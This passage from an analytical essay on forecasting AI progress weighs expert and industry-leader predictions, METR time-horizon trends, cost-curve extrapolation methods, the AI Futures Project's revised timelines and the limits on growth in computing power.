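It is hard to distinguish between these explanations using only the predicted dates. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) compared public predictions made since 2000 and found that about 85% of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. AI Impacts puts the medians at 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Grace considered whether each explanation would produce a different pattern of dates. Over-optimism about one's own project might halve every estimate of the time remaining, selection would make the AGI researchers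 look like the most optimistic part of the wider field, and real expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. All of these roughly fitted the data, which included only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers.

### Optimism in Delphi surveys and in daily work

Some of the most direct evidence from other technologies comes from Delphi surveys, in which experts answer questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) uses a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Participants had rated their own knowledge, so Tichy could compare self-declared top experts with less specialised ones.

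People who rated their knowledge more highly were more optimistic. Top experts were especially optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was, and the chance to lead in exploiting it commercially. Those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy blames the experts' involvement and their neglect of the problems of making an idea work in practice (realisation) and getting people to adopt it (diffusion).

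His explanation is supported by the fact that optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, such as new ways of arranging work. If top experts were more hopeful because they had better technical information, they should have differed most from the others on the most advanced technology. Most of the difficulty with an organisational innovation is persuading people to change their habits, and technical knowledge does little to help predict whether they will. The higher optimism in business also fits his explanation, but it would also appear if companies attracted enthusiasts or rewarded confidence.

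Tichy found that the top experts expected more than the others did, but this difference of opinion is not a measure of error, since perhaps the others expected too little. Even with an exact figure for the gap, a reader would not know how many years to add to an expert's date. Measuring error requires comparing the estimates with what happened. In *The UK technology foresight programme*, Brandes (2009) did this for expert estimates from a British programme.

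An older check of this kind, *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This is evidence of error, but it doesn't show that less specialised people would have done better.

When forecasts can be checked quickly, we can compare forecasters' errors with their experience. Behavioural scientists often study nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that these scientists overestimated how well nudges work. The most experienced scientists were less biased than the novices, but their remaining bias was larger than the difference between the two groups.

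More experienced behavioural scientists were less optimistic, while in Tichy's surveys optimism rose with knowledge. Feedback may explain the difference. A behavioural scientist can run an experiment and soon learn whether a nudge worked, but a technology expert may retire before finding out whether a forecast was right.

Research on software development gives some support to Tichy's side. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a literature review, cites a study in which people in technical roles, such as developers, gave more optimistic estimates for web development tasks than people in non-technical roles, such as managers. According to the review, knowing more about a task can therefore make an estimate less accurate. But developers also do the work, so their optimism could come from involvement rather than knowledge.

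*Desirability bias in foresight* analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants rated developments they wanted as more likely than neutral ones, and developments they did not want as less likely. Later rounds reduced this bias but did not always remove it. In AI, it could push forecasts in either direction, because some of the people building the technology also fear it.

### Insiders who expected too little

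People can be too pessimistic about their own industry. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that energy experts expected the costs of new technologies to fall more slowly than they did. The researchers compared the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019 with forecasts starting from various past years, some from experts and others from simple models that continued past cost declines.

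CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts' median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. The models' medians also tended to be too high, but they were closer to the real costs, and the models' ranges contained the real costs much more often. The experts were thus too pessimistic about costs and too confident in their forecasts.

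The sample is small, and the forecasts covered at most ten years. The technologies were also related, so one unexpected change in policy could have made several of them cheaper at once. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces transformed the whole sector. The bias isn't universal even in energy, since the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament were too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture. Fye and colleagues found errors in both directions about equally often across many technologies.

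Concern for reputation may have made the energy experts cautious. Gambhir, a researcher, told Quartz that an expert who predicts an 80% fall in a cost over ten years risks "getting laughed out of the room", even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. Some experts seem to have waited for evidence before becoming more optimistic. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a survey held after five years of falling wind power costs. The experts' new estimates implied that wind might supply more energy than people had previously anticipated.

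AI researchers have been similarly cautious about their own jobs. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, they expected machines to take over AI research later than truck driving, retail sales or surgery. This could be vanity, or people may know the difficulties they meet every day in their own work and imagine other people's work as simpler. That would fit Tichy's explanation that his experts overlooked problems customers and managers would have to deal with.

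### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies have more money at stake than most survey respondents and earlier access to new systems. The table lists some of their best-known dated predictions. The wording comes from a May 2026 NDTV report, Barfield's *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (2025), and a Futurism article quoted in The Glittering Eye's blog post *Why Was He Wrong?* The prediction about agents joining the workforce is in the words of *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions.

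| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AGI, "smarter than the smartest human", is "probably next year, within two years" | Missed for 2025; no agreed test for 2026 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), October 2024 | AGI "could come as early as 2026" | Sets no deadline |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
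| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of code" within six months | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI "better than humans at almost everything" not much later than 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, February 2026 | Superintelligence within two years | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), May 2026 | AGI by 2029 or 2030 | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct. The correct one came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning about AI, who predicted that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The three settled predictions by company leaders were all wrong.

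Todd judges the leaders much less harshly. He writes that readers would have "done pretty well" if they had assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* likewise predicts slower progress than the leaders do, but maybe only by a few years. The two sources are not fully independent, because 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, also published the article with Todd's own 2025 forecasts. Critics accused him of believing company hype in that article, so he has some interest in the leaders turning out to be roughly right.

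The two verdicts differ partly because AI Forecast Ledger records only whether an event happened by its deadline, while Todd considers how late it was. In the Ledger, a prediction that comes true a month late counts the same as one that never does. Amodei's prediction about code missed its own deadline in September 2025, although Futurism noted that it is hard to measure who writes most of the world's code. Todd's longer limit of 18 months ran out in September 2026, and by the end of that year AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. That is narrower than writing 90% of all code, so even by Todd's rule the prediction is right only if Amodei meant companies like his own.

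A forecast's grade also depends on which question the grader asks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training for the job. AI Forecast Ledger marked this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. Those figures show that his career advice was bad, but they don't directly measure whether software could read scans better, because hospitals can use such software and still hire more radiologists.

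Three of the four failed predictions in AI Forecast Ledger, those about radiologists, code and agents in the workforce, depended on how far people adopt AI. Adoption is the kind of problem that Tichy's top experts neglected. The one successful prediction required only that a system solve enough problems in a competition. Five cases cannot establish a pattern, especially when they were chosen for being the "loudest" predictions. But they suggest that a company leader's predicted date for a new ability may deserve more trust than a predicted date for when most businesses will use it.

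Lists of failures are even less useful for working out how often insiders are wrong. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* contains six predictions made between 1970 and 2025, starting with a disputed one by Minsky. All six failed, as the title implies. Keenable points out that a missed deadline doesn't show whether the technology will arrive later.

### Companies and universities

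Researchers at AI companies, not only their chief executives, disagree with academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to an interview and, in August and September 2025, spoke to the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

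The interviews covered AI that can do AI research, and whether it could start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than before. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would require new ideas. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change. Only two participants clearly rejected the possibility that AI could improve itself in this way.

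Participants' explanations matched three of the four reasons for early dates, all except involvement. A former company researcher thought first-hand experience mattered most, because people inside the companies remember the objections of two and four years ago and have seen them proved false. Others said believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors, which gives them a motive to exaggerate.

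Academics have incentives too, and theirs encourage doubt. One professor said that in a university, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that anyone who brought up the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. If that is right, academics are not a neutral standard for measuring the companies' bias, because some of the gap between the two groups' predictions may come from academics giving later dates than they would in private.

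Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested a simpler explanation to Barfield. People who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join a company spending heavily on them. The gap would then be due more to who chose to work there than to what they learned on the job. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, was less charitable, saying that the companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off".

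Career choice almost certainly explains some of the gap, but it can't easily explain why opinions change among people who already have the job. The heads of several companies moved their predicted dates earlier around the start of 2025, though none had just changed careers. New results could explain that, and so could a new round of fundraising. A better test would be to ask doctoral students for their predictions before they take their first jobs, and again a few years later. If career choice is the cause, the gap would already exist in the first answers. If the gap appeared only later, it would have to come from something about the job, such as information, involvement or pressure, and the accuracy of the later predictions would help to show which.

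The four former company researchers provide a rough version of such a test, since they had seen the technology from the inside but no longer depended on the company. They had mixed views on how clear the path was. One would expect this if employers influence opinion, but people who doubt the company's plans may also be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to settle the question.

A professor from China said that companies there were mainly interested in making money from applications, and that people in China did not think an intelligence explosion was possible. Field and colleagues consider their evidence on national differences speculative. But if the professor is right, working for an AI company with commercial goals is not enough to make people expect rapid change, and local culture must matter too.

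The study as a whole also has limits. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme, whose members may be unusually willing to take an intelligence explosion seriously. One researcher devised all the categories for sorting the answers. A larger survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Barfield cites, found that more than three quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This confirms that scepticism was common among researchers in early 2025, but it doesn't show when they expected AGI, since someone could agree with the statement and still expect the necessary new idea within a year.

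### How far to discount an insider's date

No single correction would have worked in the past. AGI researchers' public predictions from before 2000 had a median date of 1988, according to AI Impacts, which warns that the data are noisy. Adding 20 years to that date would not have been enough. Since 2022, however, forecasters who added years to AI companies' predictions have often been less accurate than the companies. Musk said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away, and adding one more year would not have made most of those predictions correct. Experts' forecasts of energy costs were too pessimistic, so they needed the opposite correction.

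Even a rule that fits recent events gives no clear answer for later ones. Todd's rule turns six months into as much as 18, which could mean adding a year or tripling the wait. In May 2026, Hassabis said AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2030, which was three to four years away. Adding a year gives 2030 or 2031, tripling the wait gives roughly 2035 to 2038, and adding the full two decades that AI Impacts allows for selection gives about 2050. Todd's evidence comes from forecasts whose dates have passed, so it can't show which correction is right for AGI.

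It helps to check whether an insider's predicted date changes over time. In January 2025 Hassabis said that AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030, and his date from May 2026 falls within that range. In 2023 Amodei expected something like AGI in two to three years, and in early 2025 he again said two to three years. That shift is a reason for some doubt, although a date can also stay the same because the forecaster ignores new evidence. AI Forecast Ledger also lists a prediction by Hassabis of five to ten years, so he has not been perfectly consistent either.

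When a company expects a specific ability within a year or so, a reader should probably be only slightly skeptical of the date, because the staff may already have seen an early version. Predictions about widespread use deserve more skepticism. The leaders' dates for AGI seem reasonable as early possibilities, and the recent record is a reason not to dismiss them altogether. But there is little evidence for treating them as medians. The three predictions already proved wrong and the companies' interest in attracting investment both count against doing so.

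Correcting an insider's forecast also means widening the range, as well as shifting the date. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that technology experts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside the ranges they give. When an insider predicts 2029 or 2030, the narrowness of that range may therefore be a bigger mistake than its midpoint.

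## Extrapolating measured trends

The dates insiders predict reflect their hopes as well as their knowledge, and no fixed correction has worked for long. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by measuring how fast something has been improving and extending the trend. Simple models that do this predicted energy costs better than experts did, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament a rule that continued the current trend did at least as well as the individual participants. It is less obvious what to measure for AI.

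### Costs that fell on schedule

Most of the evidence concerns production costs, because people have recorded them for a long time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares how well six proposed laws of progress forecast the costs of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. It uses yearly cost and production figures covering 10 to 39 years. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, first applied to aircraft in 1936, they fall by a constant percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. The other four laws use the number made each year, combine other laws, or add a delay to one.

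The researchers fitted each law to the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with the later data. This test matters because a flexible formula can fit past data very well and still forecast badly. One law that combined Moore's and Wright's fitted well but forecast badly, and they dropped it.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. Their accuracy was similar because production usually grew exponentially, and in that case the two laws predict nearly the same costs. The size of the forecast errors depended much more on the technology than on which law was used.

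Forecast errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The upper end of the range was four times the lower end for 2020 and about 27 times for 2030.

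Using both laws together gives little protection against forecast errors. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Both laws extrapolate from the same history, so their agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

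yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after one that raises the cost, the cost continues falling from the higher level. The forecast therefore has to start from the latest cost. If it were a straight line drawn through the data, it would have the cost return to that line.

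Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster estimates it from the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. This error repeats every year, so it adds up faster than the shocks do, but it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well, and is close to 1 unless the record is short.

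The logarithm of transistor cost, for example, fell by an average of 0.50 a year, which means the cost fell by about 39% a year, with shocks of about 0.24 in the logarithm. With a 20-year record, a ten-year forecast has a typical error of 4.1 shocks, or a factor of about 2.7 in cost. Since the cost should fall about 150-fold in those ten years, that error equals only about two years of progress. With a five-year record, the typical error grows to nearly four years of progress.

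Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. It worked well once they allowed for good and bad years coming in runs, which makes the errors larger. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless.

The test is probably somewhat too favourable to extrapolation. The researchers chose the 53 technologies by looking at each one's whole record, so they were more likely to leave out one whose costs had stopped falling halfway. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, is among the 13 they left out. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a book published in 1972, just before the 1973 oil crisis. Still, experts hardly did better where the trend was bad. For decades, their forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in America were too low by a factor of about three.

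Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which is a warning for anyone extrapolating AI.

### How METR measures AI

AI ability has no natural unit like dollars per kilowatt-hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed measuring it by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works. AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

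METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. They come to each task without background, like a new employee, so someone who knew the project would probably be faster. For some tasks METR has to estimate the time instead. AI agents then attempt every task several times, and METR fits a curve to their results:

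p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 16 hours and β is 0.83, for example, the 80% horizon is about 3 hours.

The first results, in March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the doubling time.

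| Models released | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the change, because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The other rows show that the doubling time depends on the starting year and the choice of tasks. Starting the fit later reveals a recent speed-up sooner, but it also leaves fewer data points, so one unusually good model can look like a new trend.

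In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra had to choose between the old rate and the new one to forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year's end (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. Todd made the same compromise between the two rates in his own forecasts, with the same result.

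She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of METR's tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The estimate also depended on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) calculated that if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12, because fewer failures on easy tasks make the curve steeper. Without METR's public tasks, the horizon would have been about 7 hours.

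The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on the chart is too high but its slope is correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But this reanalysis kept the same tasks, and when METR changed them, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth.

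Doublings also probably don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of an hour, so some of the growth before 2025 was probably easier to achieve. But growth was no slower afterwards. Opus 4.6, released about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon around three and a half doublings longer.

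When METR added the Mythos preview in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its next major results came on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

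### From a horizon to a date

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster must decide how long a task AI should be able to do, and how reliably. Suppose the target is a work-year, about 2,000 hours, with 80% success. Starting from the Mythos preview's 3 hours in May 2026, the horizon must grow 667-fold, or about 9.4 doublings. That takes about 37 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 66 months if it doubles every seven.

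The table repeats the calculation for other targets. It assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, the longest that METR could measure reliably. The 99% horizon comes from the same curve.

| Target | Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 80% | 3 hours | 5.8 | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
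| Work-year | 80% | 3 hours | 9.4 | June 2029 | November 2031 |
| Work-year | 99% | 4 minutes | 15 | May 2031 | February 2035 |

The last row is the least certain. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. But an employer might well want 99% reliability for work that nobody checks.

Nearly all the tasks are about software, so none of these is a date for HLMI. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some occupation is a hundred times shorter and grows at the same rate, it needs another 6.6 doublings to catch up, which adds between two and four years. If it grows more slowly, the delay is longer, and this trend doesn't provide a growth rate for physical work.

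Measurements from real work can give quite different dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and put METR's curve through them, the 50% horizon grew from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 17. If these trends continue, the 50% horizon will reach a work-year in late 2030 and the 80% horizon in 2046.

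Two success rates are far too few to fit a curve, and 17 minutes lies well outside the range of the tasks, so neither year is much use as a forecast. The calculation does help explain a dispute. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's figures that the 80% horizon on real work is growing dramatically more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That seems right at 80%, but much less so at 50%. Extrapolation cannot settle which success rate or kind of task to follow, because that depends on how closely test tasks resemble jobs.

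### Why test scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark score must stay between 0% and 100%, so it cannot rise at a constant rate for long. Steady progress usually produces an S-curve, in which the score rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off near the top. METR's formula gives this curve, for example, for a benchmark of eight-hour tasks with a β of 1 and an AI whose 50% horizon doubles every four months.

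| Time | 50% horizon | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 minutes | 3% |
| After 1 year | 2 hours | 20% |
| After 2 years | 16 hours | 67% |
| After 3 years | 128 hours | 94% |

The horizon grows eightfold every year, but the score gains 17 percentage points in the first year, 47 in the second and 27 in the third. A forecaster who extends the first year's gain in a straight line expects a score of 37% after two years, when the true figure is 67%. Extending the second year's gain in the same way overestimates the score after three years, giving 114% instead of 94%.

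The usual remedy is to convert scores into odds and extrapolate the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), which can rise in a straight line as long as progress continues. On the FrontierMath benchmark, the best score rose from 2% to about 40% during 2025. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points per month, it would reach about 65% by September 2026. Extrapolating the log-odds instead gives 87%, much closer to the actual 94%.

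Extrapolating in log-odds depends on good starting points. Someone who measured the year's progress from the score of about 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024 would have forecast only about 51% by September 2026 with log-odds, hardly more than with a straight line. Forecasters who extrapolated scores in a straight line predicted too little progress, partly because scores follow a curve and partly because progress was faster than their data suggested.

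Time horizons have no maximum, since there is always a longer task, but their growth could still slow. METR has not fitted an S-curve to them because it has seen no sign of one, and because the lower half of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth. Tiny differences in the early data would therefore lead to very different estimates of where growth levels off. The current data are about equally consistent with the trend continuing for a decade and with it flattening next year.

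### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, show how extrapolations change as new data arrive. The scenario had AI take over coding in 2027, but by the end of 2025 two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave median dates later than 2027 for that step. They call such an AI the Automated Coder, meaning one so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

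| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. METR's new task collection showed faster growth, and newly measured models continued it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation, that cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so perhaps a third of the change came from his judgement about the horizon required rather than the measured trend.

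By August the group had become less comfortable with horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear which finite horizon, if any, would amount to an Automated Coder. They added two other measures, company revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would need 20. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it will go from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

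All three measures gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Experience with Moore's and Wright's laws suggests more caution. Horizons, uplift and revenue all reflect the same boom, so if it ends early, the dates based on them will probably all be wrong. Lifland's 80% interval, from June 2027 to October 2070, allowed for this much better than his median did.

Then the trend seemed to change. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to data on training and on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that the company was improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI to develop AI.

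In the August version of the group's model, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all, including Kokotajlo, now expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast returned the group to the scenario's original year after nearly two years of revisions. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

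The new dates depend heavily on a few recent data points. When the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the November speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027, three months away. When it also required them to match a smaller speed-up in May, the median moved later, because growth between the two points was slower. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm answer.

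METR was more cautious about the speed-up. Its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He complained that people were reacting to one report after neglecting months of earlier signs.

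Extrapolation could not have predicted the change, because a trend line contains no information about when its slope will change. To predict that, a forecaster needs a theory of what drives the trend and what could alter it. It is also not yet clear how long the faster rate will last. Farmer and Lafond's formula shows that a short record makes a forecast less certain, even if the underlying rate never changes again. For a forecast three years ahead, the part in brackets is 4.3 with seven years of data, roughly the length of METR's whole series, and 12 with only the single year since the speed-up began.

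## Can the growth in computing power, data and research continue?

AI progress depends mostly on the computing power, data, better algorithms and research labour that AI companies put into it. AI now supplies some of the research labour. If one of these inputs stops growing, progress will probably slow, however steady the past trend looks. Some of the limits on these inputs are easier to forecast than AI itself, because power stations and chip factories take years to build.

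### Computing power

The computing power used to train the largest models ("training compute") had been growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined the limits to that growth in 2024. That is faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s (twofold a year) or genome sequencing grew between 2008 and 2015 (3.3-fold a year). If the pace held until 2030, the largest training run would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about as large.

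The researchers estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity, one site | 500 to 15,000 |
| Electricity, many linked sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays inside the computation | 150,000 to 5 million |

Training consists of steps that have to follow one another, so beyond some point adding chips no longer makes it faster (last row). Electricity is the tightest limit. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips, which needed 1,700 watts each including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs to cut the power needed by a factor of 24,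 so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All American data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts.

Epoch AI concluded that the 10,000-fold increase was probably possible, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. Companies could get more power by building gas or solar plants, but these take three to five years to build, so companies would have to order plants for 2030 by about 2027. Epoch AI did not examine in depth whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

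By late 2026, companies were clearly willing to spend heavily on more computing power. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's report on its third-quarter results. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

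Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, updated in November 2026. That roughly matches the growth implied by Nvidia's sales if each dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. It is also well below fourfold. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of them or running for longer, but not indefinitely.

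The main argument for a slowdown is that spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. Nvidia's sales are running at about $463 billion a year, or 0.4% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. If they kept doubling every year, they would reach 1.5% of today's world output by the end of 2028 and 6% by the end of 2030. Around 2035 they would exceed everything the world produces, even if the economy grew by 5% a year, so their growth has to slow well before then. Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, computing power grows about 1.05 × 1.3 = 1.37-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take more than seven years, compared with less than two and a half at the current pace.

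Some forecasters expect the slowdown to begin around 2028. An economy can spend far more than 1.5% of its output on something it values, so the date depends on whether AI earns enough to pay for the chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Even its slower recent growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, much faster than spending on chips is growing. But OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If other companies' sales also level off, investors could lose patience before 2028.

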